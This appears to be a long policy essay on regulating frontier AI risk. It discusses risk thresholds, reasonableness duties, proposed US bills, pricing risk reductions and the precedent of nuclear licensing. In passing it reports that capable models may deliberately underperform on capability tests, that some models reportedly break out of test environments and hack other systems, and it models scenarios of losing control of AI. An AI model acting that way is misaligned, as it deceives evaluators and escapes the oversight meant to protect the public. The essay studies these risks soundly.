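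If the harm is irreversible, nobody can use the first accident to learn what is reasonable. Small risks also add up, even though each release might be reasonable on its own. If each new generation of models carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one is nearly 10 percent after ten generations and nearly 40 percent after fifty.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the remaining danger directly by stating how likely a given harm may be before an activity has to stop or change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example with the numbers left blank: the chance that criminals use a model to do a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

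They think such thresholds have several advantages. A company that has to set its limit in advance can't wait to see an estimate and then decide the risk is acceptable. The same units work for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the company can spend consistently on both. Developers can still choose their safeguards, so the rule doesn't lock in today's methods. Companies would also have to act on their risk estimates instead of just producing them.

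The main argument against risk thresholds is that the risk is extremely hard to estimate. Companies would also be tempted to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty would make those estimates hard to challenge. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no assessor estimates the whole risk. Regulators would have to decide which of a general-purpose technology's many effects to count, and make moral choices such as how much to value future generations.

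For these reasons Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Suppose the risk threshold limits a model to adding one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that 100 people a year would attempt such an attack, and that a model able to guide a novice would raise each person's chance of success by one in a million. The model would then add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, ten times the limit. The ability to guide a novice therefore becomes the capability threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it needs safeguards that stop at least 90% of attempts. If the true number of attempts were 1,000 a year, the safeguards would have to stop at least 99%.

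Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would let thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if developers may count the danger from competitors' models as part of the baseline, each can justify a reckless release by pointing to the others.

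### Company policies and other industries

Frontier developers' published policies rely mostly on capability thresholds. When Koessler and colleagues reviewed the early policies in 2024, they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, if few people would misuse the capability or society has good defenses, but it could equally make one too loose. A company whose model crosses a capability threshold usually has to add safeguards, a weaker consequence than having to stop.

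Older industries more often put a number on the harmful event. The figures below come from Koessler and colleagues, except the one for dams. That figure is a guideline the US Bureau of Reclamation uses to decide when the case for reinforcing a dam becomes stronger.

| Activity | Event | Upper limit or guideline |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
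| Federal dams in the western United States | The dam fails | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British nuclear power | A given member of the public dies | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Transport of dangerous substances in Britain | An accident kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland | An accident kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion a year |

At the aviation limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have one such failure a century. The last two rows concern the same number of deaths, yet the British limit is 100,000 times looser than the Swiss one. A regulator who wanted to borrow a limit for AI could therefore find precedents for widely different numbers.

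A numerical limit also means little until someone decides which risks it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. With AI, a limit of one in 100,000 for each model would allow a total risk of about one in 1,000 if a hundred models each reached it. A limit meant to prevent catastrophe would have to cover the combined risk, and regulators would then have to divide that limit among competing companies.

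### Losses with no known bound

A badly built bridge can kill many people, but not a billion. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that frontier AI developers, by contrast, can't say in advance how bad the worst outcome would be. They write as individuals in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization known for its pessimism about advanced AI.

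One paper examined safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a way to estimate that risk. The authors argue that by carrying on anyway, a company assumes that any danger its policy leaves out is small.

Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic made no commitments about highly persuasive models because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. In the same policy, it promised a "compelling case" that it had not left any substantial danger unevaluated. Collman and colleagues object that a poor understanding of a danger is no evidence that it is small. They make a similar point about tests, which show the least a model can do. Users may later get more out of the model,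 and a capable model may underperform on purpose. A result below a capability threshold therefore doesn't prove that the model is below it.

Under a reasonableness duty, an ALARP argument covers only the hazards on its list, so a danger that nobody listed gets no safeguard of its own. The duty can also mislead when losses have no known bound, because the value of a safeguard then depends mostly on the size of the worst case, which the developer knows least about.

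Collman and colleagues would have companies estimate their total risk, including the part due to dangers they haven't thought of, and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This is stricter than what companies were doing, but it sets no fixed limit, so a company could still take an enormous risk for an enormous expected benefit. The rule also depends on estimates that Collman and colleagues think companies are bad at making. They answer that a written guess is better than a hidden one, because other people can criticize it. That seems right, but it does more to justify publishing estimates than to show where a limit should be.

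The authors also believe that creating artificial superintelligence with the field's present understanding would most likely end in disaster. That is already a strong reason for a ban, so someone who accepts it hardly needs the argument about gaps in company policies.

### What would replace "reasonable"

By the fall of 2026, a wide range of American groups wanted the government to set AI safety standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations in asking for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). None of the proposals below is law.

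| Proposal | What replaces "reasonable" | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A regulator's approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Standards set by the government | Before a company uses or releases a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A legal definition of what nobody may build | Before development |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Payment for the harm, however careful the developer was | After a catastrophe |

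Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing system, in which independent organizations evaluate advanced models and a new regulator in the Commerce Department decides whether developers may release them. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

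Licensing changes who decides and when, but it doesn't settle how safe is safe enough, because the regulator still needs grounds for refusing a license. The NRC has licensed reactors for decades under a standard, "adequate protection", that has no numerical definition. But a licensing agency can at least refuse an application when the applicant has no affordable safeguards left to add, which a reasonableness duty alone doesn't allow.

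The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican are drafting in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters if a model could escape or do damage inside the company that built it. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Limiting capability gains would address risks that accumulate over many releases, which a rule applied to one model at a time would miss. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the major bills but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately.

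Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go furthest. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A developer could not defend itself by citing its precautions or the system's benefits. A ban is the natural rule for anyone who thinks the harm would be irreversible and the safeguards are unproven. Its weak point is the definition of superintelligence. Nobody has built an undisputed example, so legislators have to define it by its expected features. Reason magazine reported in November 2026 that the bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, and argued that this would criminalize AI that people already use. A list broad enough to stop developers from working around it would also ban much that is harmless.

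Strict liability would let developers build what they like but make them pay for any catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would declare frontier AI development an "abnormally dangerous activity". Courts use this category for activities whose risks reasonable care cannot eliminate, and the bill's findings describe frontier AI development as one. A developer would be liable if its model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion in property damage within a year or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It could not avoid liability by showing that it had followed industry practice or that the model had acted unexpectedly, and it could not use contracts to shift liability to its customers.

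In theory, making developers pay for all the harm they cause solves the problem of the careful developer with a dangerous model. Suppose the earlier model, with its one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, earns its developer $5 billion a year. Under a reasonableness duty, the developer releases it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to pay an average of $10 billion a year, so it would keep the model off the market.

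But a company can't pay more than it has. If the whole company is worth $500 billion, a one-in-1,000 chance of losing everything costs its owners an expected $500 million a year, and releasing the model is profitable again. The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance, and no insurer could cover $10 trillion anyway. Strict liability would work much better for a disaster that did $2 billion in damage, which a large developer could pay for, but for the worst cases it has the same limits as negligence law.

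### A limit above the duty

The strongest reply to these critics is that a reasonableness duty can be combined with a fixed limit on risk. Britain pairs the duty with an intolerable level of risk, above which cost is almost never a defense. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries combine an upper threshold with an ALARP duty below it. If the upper limit for AI were one in 100,000 a year, the developer with the one-in-1,000 model could not release it, however valuable it was. If better safeguards brought the risk down to one in 200,000, the developer could release the model but would still have to adopt any other improvement that was cheap enough.

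Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that US Senate negotiators wanted a similar combination of a duty of care for AI companies and a government power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas the MONITOR and SAFE proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

Someone would have to choose the limit, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to do it. They say regulators could look at the risks people accept in daily life, copy the limits used in other industries, or weigh costs and benefits from scratch. Most regulators have copied other industries. If an AI regulator copied the British limit for members of the public, no one could face more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year. Because human extinction would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying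 from it equals the chance that it happens, so the limit would rule out any yearly chance of extinction above one in 10,000. Somebody who puts the chance at 10 percent over the next decade is estimating about 1 percent a year, which is a hundred times the limit. And since regulators usually set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once, one in 10,000 is probably too generous.

Weighing benefits from scratch would be harder. Shipping regulators have used aviation to estimate how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. A national regulator can also solve only part of the problem of consent, because Congress can speak for Americans, but most of the people who would die in a global catastrophe live elsewhere.

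Companies will try to influence the choice too. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it already was. Vague wording would leave even more room for such influence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act refers to "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which means little until someone specifies what is acceptable and to whom.

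A developer can make a good case that a small model meets a strict limit if the model fails even basic tests of dangerous skills. For frontier models, several companies conceded in 2025 that they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, and nobody has a method reliable enough to show that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in 100,000. The effect of a strict limit would then depend almost entirely on who had the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that they were under the limit, frontier models would in effect be banned until methods improved, whereas a regulator who had to prove that they were over it could hardly ever stop anyone.

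A regulator could avoid this choice by turning the limit into capability thresholds and required safeguards, much as Koessler and colleagues advise companies to do, and by keeping the power to block a model that fails. Inspectors can check whether a model passes a test far more easily than they can check a probability. Some rules need no probability, such as a rule that a model must not break out of its test environment. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies' models already do this and "hack other companies' systems", so some current systems would break even that simple rule.

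## Whether reductions in AI risk can be measured and priced

Under a reasonableness duty, a developer must estimate how much each safeguard would reduce the danger from its model, though it need not prove how dangerous the model is overall. For most safeguards, nobody can yet make this estimate with any precision. Forecasters asked about the same kind of disease outbreak have given probabilities that differ 200-fold, so whether a safeguard is worth its cost can depend on whose forecast is used. A regulator could still enforce the duty, but mainly by requiring specific practices rather than by checking developers' estimates.

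### The test as a formula

Written as a formula, the duty requires a safeguard if

cost ≤ D × Δp × N × V

D is the disproportion factor, which is 1 in a plain cost-benefit test and higher in Britain. Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, N is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and V is the value of preventing one death. The cost and the probability must cover the same period, such as a year.

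American agencies routinely set V at around $10 million or more, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*. With V at $10 million and D at 1, a developer would have to spend up to these amounts:

| Cut in probability | Catastrophe kills 1 million | Catastrophe kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $80 billion |
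| 1 in 1 billion | $10,000 | $80 million |

A disproportion factor of 10 would multiply every amount by ten, but a regulator can settle the factor by choosing one and publishing it. It can set V the same way, and N follows from the disaster it wants to prevent. But it can't simply choose Δp, which changes the amount 100,000-fold between the top and bottom of the table.

Suppose a monitoring system costs $200 million a year and might prevent a biological attack that would kill a million people. At a disproportion factor of 1, the developer has to install it if it reduces the yearly chance of the attack by at least one in 50,000. If the developer's analysts estimate the reduction at one in 60,000 and the regulator's analysts estimate it at one in 40,000, they disagree about whether the developer is breaking the law, and no experiment could show who is right.

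### When the stakes are extreme

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the formula can justify almost any decision. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion is therefore worth $80 million, but nobody could distinguish a cut that small from no cut or from a slight increase. A regulator could demand a $50 million audit because it might reduce the risk slightly, and the developer could reply that the audit would take engineers away from safety work that might reduce it slightly more.

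Counting future generations makes this worse. Longtermists, who think the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, point out that extinction would also prevent every later life. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that one prominent version of this argument would require everyone alive today to accept enormous sacrifices to make such a catastrophe less likely, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on such a demand. They think governments should use standard cost-benefit analysis, which they say already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

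Even if future people are left out, there are still eight billion living ones, and pricing the risk to them is part of the problem. The value of a statistical life reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. It can't be scaled up indefinitely to larger ones, because people run out of money. By Jones's figures, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is already more than a year's GDP per person. That figure assumes a value of $10 million per life, which also reflects American incomes, and most of the eight billion are much poorer.

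*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a different cap from computer security. It explains that Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37 percent of the loss it would expect without protection. A developer facing a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe expects to lose $10 billion a year, so it would spend at most $3.7 billion. The result assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the last, and it does not allow for the British preference for safety. The cap also doesn't help with extinction, because the expected loss is so large that 37 percent of it is still absurdly large.

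A more practical remedy is for a regulator to count only risk reductions large enough for a test or an incident record to support. This would exclude claims about one chance in a billion, but it would also exclude some small precautions that work.

### What AI has in place of a dose meter

The NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem comes from the same kind of formula. A technician can measure the dose with and without a shield, so only the harm per unit of dose is in doubt. Joslin and colleagues note that below about 10 rem, studies of exposed people can't show whether risk rises in a straight line, rises in a curve or begins only above a threshold.

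That is a serious gap, but a regulator can fill it with one assumption that applies to every plant. If the true risk per rem is a tenth of the official figure, the NRC overvalues every shield by a factor of ten, and plants still rank their shields in the right order. An AI developer, by contrast, would need a separate estimate of Δp for each safeguard against each kind of catastrophe.

Capability tests are the closest equivalent to a radiation dose meter for AI risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues favor one that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, averaged 22 steps with a larger computing budget and finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

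Anyone with the same setup can repeat the test, but the readings are rough. Scores keep rising as testers give a model more computing power, so a result means little unless that amount is fixed. The samples are also small. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 3 and 56 percent. Even a perfect score would measure only what the model can do, not how many criminals would use it or how well their targets would defend themselves.

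Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that the results depend on the testers' skill and imagination, and that real users may behave differently. Testing one model at a time can also miss dangers that arise when people combine models that each passed. If a red team finds 12 ways around a safeguard and the developer fixes them all, the model is probably safer, but nobody knows how many remain.

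Getting a probability requires asking experts for one or building a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. Analysts choose a scenario, such as a ransomware attack, and break it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage done. They estimate these values for attackers without AI, then ask experts how each would change if attackers had a model with a given test score. A computer samples from each expert's range of uncertainty and combines the results, repeating this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible losses. The aim is to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90 percent confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

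### How far apart the estimates are

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and again if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the average estimate fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

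A fall of about ten percentage points could serve as the formula's Δp, but its value depends on the size of the catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Preventing a million deaths is worth $10 trillion at $10 million each, so a ten-point cut would justify spending $1 trillion on safeguards over the five years. If the experts were picturing a $100 billion loss, it would justify $10 billion. The survey also didn't list any safeguards, so the experts may have had different ones in mind, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can work out what the safeguards would cost.

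The survey's 95 percent confidence interval for the 21.5 percent figure runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval describes uncertainty about the experts' average, and it can be narrow for a large group even when the members disagree widely or are all wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closer to pricing actual safeguards. It asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent with two safeguards: developers would keep their models private and resistant to users' attempts to get around the rules, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders.

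The safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points. For a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people, that reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year. This figure is usable and suggests that the two safeguards together are well worth having. But it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the AI developers' part, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a duty on them.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare forecasts with the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from summer 2025. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. Only 5 percent did, compared with 7 percent of the internet group, a difference small enough to be chance.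 People chosen for their forecasting record made the most accurate predictions, and virologists made the least accurate.

Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most participants in the earlier study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The table gives the estimates they made before learning the trial's results, along with the value of a safeguard that would halve the risk.

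| Forecaster | Chance of an outbreak in 2028 | Value of halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.005% | $25 million |
| Median | 0.3% | $1.5 billion |
| 75th percentile | 1% | $5 billion |

Half of the forecasters fell outside even this range. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved closer together, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. So evidence narrows the disagreement, but one trial took eight weeks and covered only a few steps toward one kind of catastrophe.

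The risk from cyberattacks should be easier to measure, since attacks happen every day. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models of attacks ranging from phishing to espionage. For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, they collected estimates from nine human experts and from an AI model playing five different experts. The humans and the AI gave similar probabilities for each step, but the AI gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and in some cases the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total losses was more than ten times the AI's.

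One human expert gave a figure for attackers using AI that was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could identify their disagreements. That is a good reason to build such models, but the numbers are not enough to convict a developer of breaking the law.

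Anterola and colleagues reached a similar position from the regulator's perspective. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that the developer of a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have if the model were open to the public to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. This implies that unrestricted access would add roughly $67 billion a year in damage. Many of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses. They declined to give a number for biological weapons because the evidence was too thin.

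### How much a country should spend

Some economists have asked how much a whole country should pay to reduce the risk of extinction. Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. In his main case, there is a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar would achieve less. Jones gives no weight to future generations.

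On these assumptions, the best amount to spend in his model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including an extinction risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

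The 15.8 percent figure seems inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. Cutting a person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 if their life is worth $10 million. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it each year for ten years comes to $134,000, four times the benefit. The March 2025 draft seems to count the cost of a ten-year program as though it lasted one year. With that corrected, the first dollar spent in the main case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so optimal spending in the model would be zero.

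Jones's simpler argument still holds. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost $8,500 per person. If that spending halved a 1 percent extinction risk, the reduction would be worth $50,000 per person. The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones had to assume.

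*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a future with risky AI to one in which people permanently give up a share of their consumption and the risk disappears. It finds that a government acting in everyone's interest would pay at least 10 percent of consumption to eliminate the risk, even at the very low odds of doom the paper attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may well be true, but a high willingness to pay for complete safety doesn't show that any available measure would provide it.

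These models are more useful to a finance ministry deciding how much research to fund than to an inspector deciding whether a developer should adopt a given safeguard. A country could be spending far too little on AI safety overall even if one developer was right to refuse a particular safeguard.

### Costs on the other side

The cost in the formula is also harder to estimate than the price of lead sheets, because much of it consists of forgone benefits. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 100,000 lives a year. Delaying it by three months to run more tests would mean 25,000 more deaths, a loss valued at $250 billion. To justify the delay, the tests would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by 2.5 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a cut of about three in a million would be enough. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large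 risks can be worth taking if AI would greatly reduce deaths from other causes.

Precautions can also slow safety research. Suppose a developer requires senior staff to approve every experiment on its most dangerous model, and this rule cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. But the rule delays a monitoring system by three months, and that system would have cut the yearly chance by one in 10,000. The delay adds one in 40,000 to the chance of a catastrophe that year, which is more than the rule removes, so the precaution makes a catastrophe more likely that year.

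In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a choice of this kind, in which a developer divides its computing power among improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. At full speed, safety gets 5 percent, and the developer takes 18 months to get from a model that automates programming to one that outperforms the best human experts. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI along the way, as a scenario rather than a forecast. If the developer moves computing power from customers to safety, mostly in the early months, the chance falls to 51 percent and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

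The developer could instead take the computing power from research on stronger models. Safety researchers would then have more time before each new level of capability arrived, but the world would also be exposed to dangerous models at each level for longer, and everyone would wait longer for the benefits. Whether this costs more than taking the computing power from customers depends largely on how much of that computing power could serve customers once the research was finished. The same safety research can therefore be priced in two ways, and a developer that wanted to avoid the work could quote the higher price.

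Some safeguards reduce one danger but increase another. If developers keep their models private, terrorists will find it harder to strip out the protections, but a few companies will have more control over a powerful technology. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power by 2030 at 18 percent, not far below the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. An engineer who installs a radiation shield can subtract the dose the installers receive from the dose the shield prevents, because both are measured in person-rem. No comparable unit exists for weighing a slightly lower chance of a pandemic against a slightly higher chance of tyranny.

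### Deciding without a precise number

Supporters of a reasonableness duty can answer that developers don't need exact probabilities, because they could rank safeguards by relative effect. If one filter blocks 60 percent of dangerous requests for $10 million and another blocks 30 percent for $20 million, the developer should buy the first, however many terrorists there are. Relative effects also depend less than absolute ones on the initial estimate of risk. In Gan's calculations, the same policy cuts a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. The first reduction is 24 percentage points and the second is 11, but the underlying hazard falls by about half in both cases.

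A developer can use a ranking of safety measures to decide what to buy first, but not when to stop. Once it has the better of two filters, whether it also needs the other depends on how large the remaining risk is. A ranking based on percentage reductions in risk also can't compare halving the risk of a blackout with halving the risk of a pandemic. A developer that bought only the top item on its list could claim to have complied, and an inspector would have no grounds to object. The law could set a safety budget and require developers to spend it on the most effective measures first, but the size of the budget would then determine how safe the models were.

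Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a further proposal to sort the likelihood and severity of AI harms into ranges that span orders of magnitude. Ranges are enough to decide whether to buy a safeguard when its cost falls outside the range of its estimated value. By the outbreak forecasts above, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth between $25 million and $5 billion, so a developer should buy it for $10 million and can refuse it at $10 billion.

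At $500 million, the range doesn't settle the question unless the law specifies which end to use. Using the high end would suit the British approach. But somebody can always find a more pessimistic forecaster, and if the high end includes extinction, the developer would again have to pay for almost anything. Joslin and colleagues think routine reliance on worst-case assumptions would similarly bias decisions about radiation toward too much caution. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies are tempted in the opposite direction. For both reasons, the regulator would have to publish the ranges itself.

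The remaining suggestion is to rely on good practice, as British inspectors usually do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that suits AI. A regulator, or the developer if there is none, decides how much risk is acceptable and translates that level into pairs of test scores. If a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous skills, its safeguards have to reach a certain score on a separate test. For example, once a model completes the simulated network attack, the developer might have to show that its safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts to misuse it. If the developer can't show this, it has to pause development.

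An inspector can check both results without estimating any probabilities. Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards once a model's success rate on the full network attack is clearly above zero, and they would keep this rule even if their dollar figures turned out to be wrong. They think the rule can be verified now but not yet enforced, because no official body has the power to audit every developer against a shared standard and penalize those that fall short.

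Defining good practice still requires someone to decide, from the same shaky estimates, whether safeguards should stop 90 or 99 percent of attempts. But the regulator makes that decision once, in public, for every developer, much as the NRC chose one figure for the risk per rem. Good practice is therefore the only one of these suggestions that leaves the duty enforceable on its own. Its weakness is that a developer could ignore a cheap new safeguard because nobody had added it to the list, and a reasonableness duty is supposed to correct that failing.

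Official ranges could fill that gap. A developer would have to adopt an unlisted safeguard if it cost less than the low end of its estimated value, and could refuse a listed one only if it cost more than the high end multiplied by the disproportion factor. For a safeguard that halved the outbreak risk, with a factor of 1, those limits would be $25 million and $5 billion. If the safeguard's cost fell between them, the developer would have to adopt it only if it was listed.

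## Whether the duty would freeze practice and favor large firms

A list of approved safeguards makes a reasonableness duty easier to enforce, but developers might then keep to the list and stop looking for anything better. The basic design of American reactors has similarly hardly changed since the 1960s, though licensing did more to cause that than ALARA did. AI safeguards would go out of date much faster than reactors did. The duty would also burden small developers more than large ones. A regulator could solve much of this by exempting developers whose models aren't dangerous, but it would have more trouble applying the duty to models that anyone can download.

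### Why American reactors stayed the same

Ordinary water cools every commercial power reactor operating in the United States. The Navy chose water-cooled reactors for its submarines in the 1950s, and utilities bought larger versions. Crawford points out that even the designs companies now call "advanced" are based on concepts engineers first tested in the 1960s.

The NRC wrote its licensing rules around the reactors it knew. Its general design criteria cover water-cooled plants "similar in design and location" to ones that already have permits. Its emergency cooling rule lists the alloys that manufacturers may use for the tubes that hold the fuel. A manufacturer with a better alloy had to ask for an exemption, even if the reactor was otherwise ordinary.

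An applicant with a familiar design can reuse analyses that the NRC has already accepted, while an applicant with a new one has to answer every question from the beginning. In Devanney's account, which Crawford summarizes, approval takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a new design costs $300 million more to approve than a familiar one and saves $50 million on each plant. The savings cover the extra cost only after six plants, so a utility that wants one plant will order the familiar design. For decades there weren't six orders to spread the cost across. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), American utilities began no reactor between 1978 and 2013 that they later finished.

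Applicants also had trouble getting the evidence that would have settled regulators' doubts. NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that needs no electric pumps to cool it in an emergency. Its cooling water contains boron, which helps hold back the chain reaction. The NRC's independent advisory committee worried that some of the boron might not return to the core during an emergency, which could let the reaction restart. NuScale's computer analyses did not convince the committee. Devanney proposed building the reactor and testing it, but a company needed a license to build even a test reactor, and it couldn't get the license until it had resolved the regulators' doubts.

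The problem could be solved. The NRC certified NuScale's design in January 2023, and that December it issued a construction permit for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. But Hermes was the first reactor not cooled by water to get such a permit in more than 50 years.

Regulators also kept the plants on old technology. They prohibited multiplexing, which sends many signals down one wire, so each sensor needed its own wire. One plant design required 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 and 1,267,000 in 1978, when digital technology should have reduced the amount. Devanney argues that multiplexing would have been safer as well as cheaper, because engineers could have sent each signal by several separate routes.

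### How much ALARA contributed

A duty to reduce radiation doses doesn't require any particular coolant or wiring. Britain, whose duty is stricter than America's, built gas-cooled reactors into the 1980s before it switched to an American water-cooled design at Sizewell B. France and South Korea also settled on water-cooled reactors, although their regulators worked very differently from the NRC, so American licensing can't fully explain the dominance of that design either. Once most of the world's engineers and suppliers know one kind of reactor, it has a large advantage under any rules.

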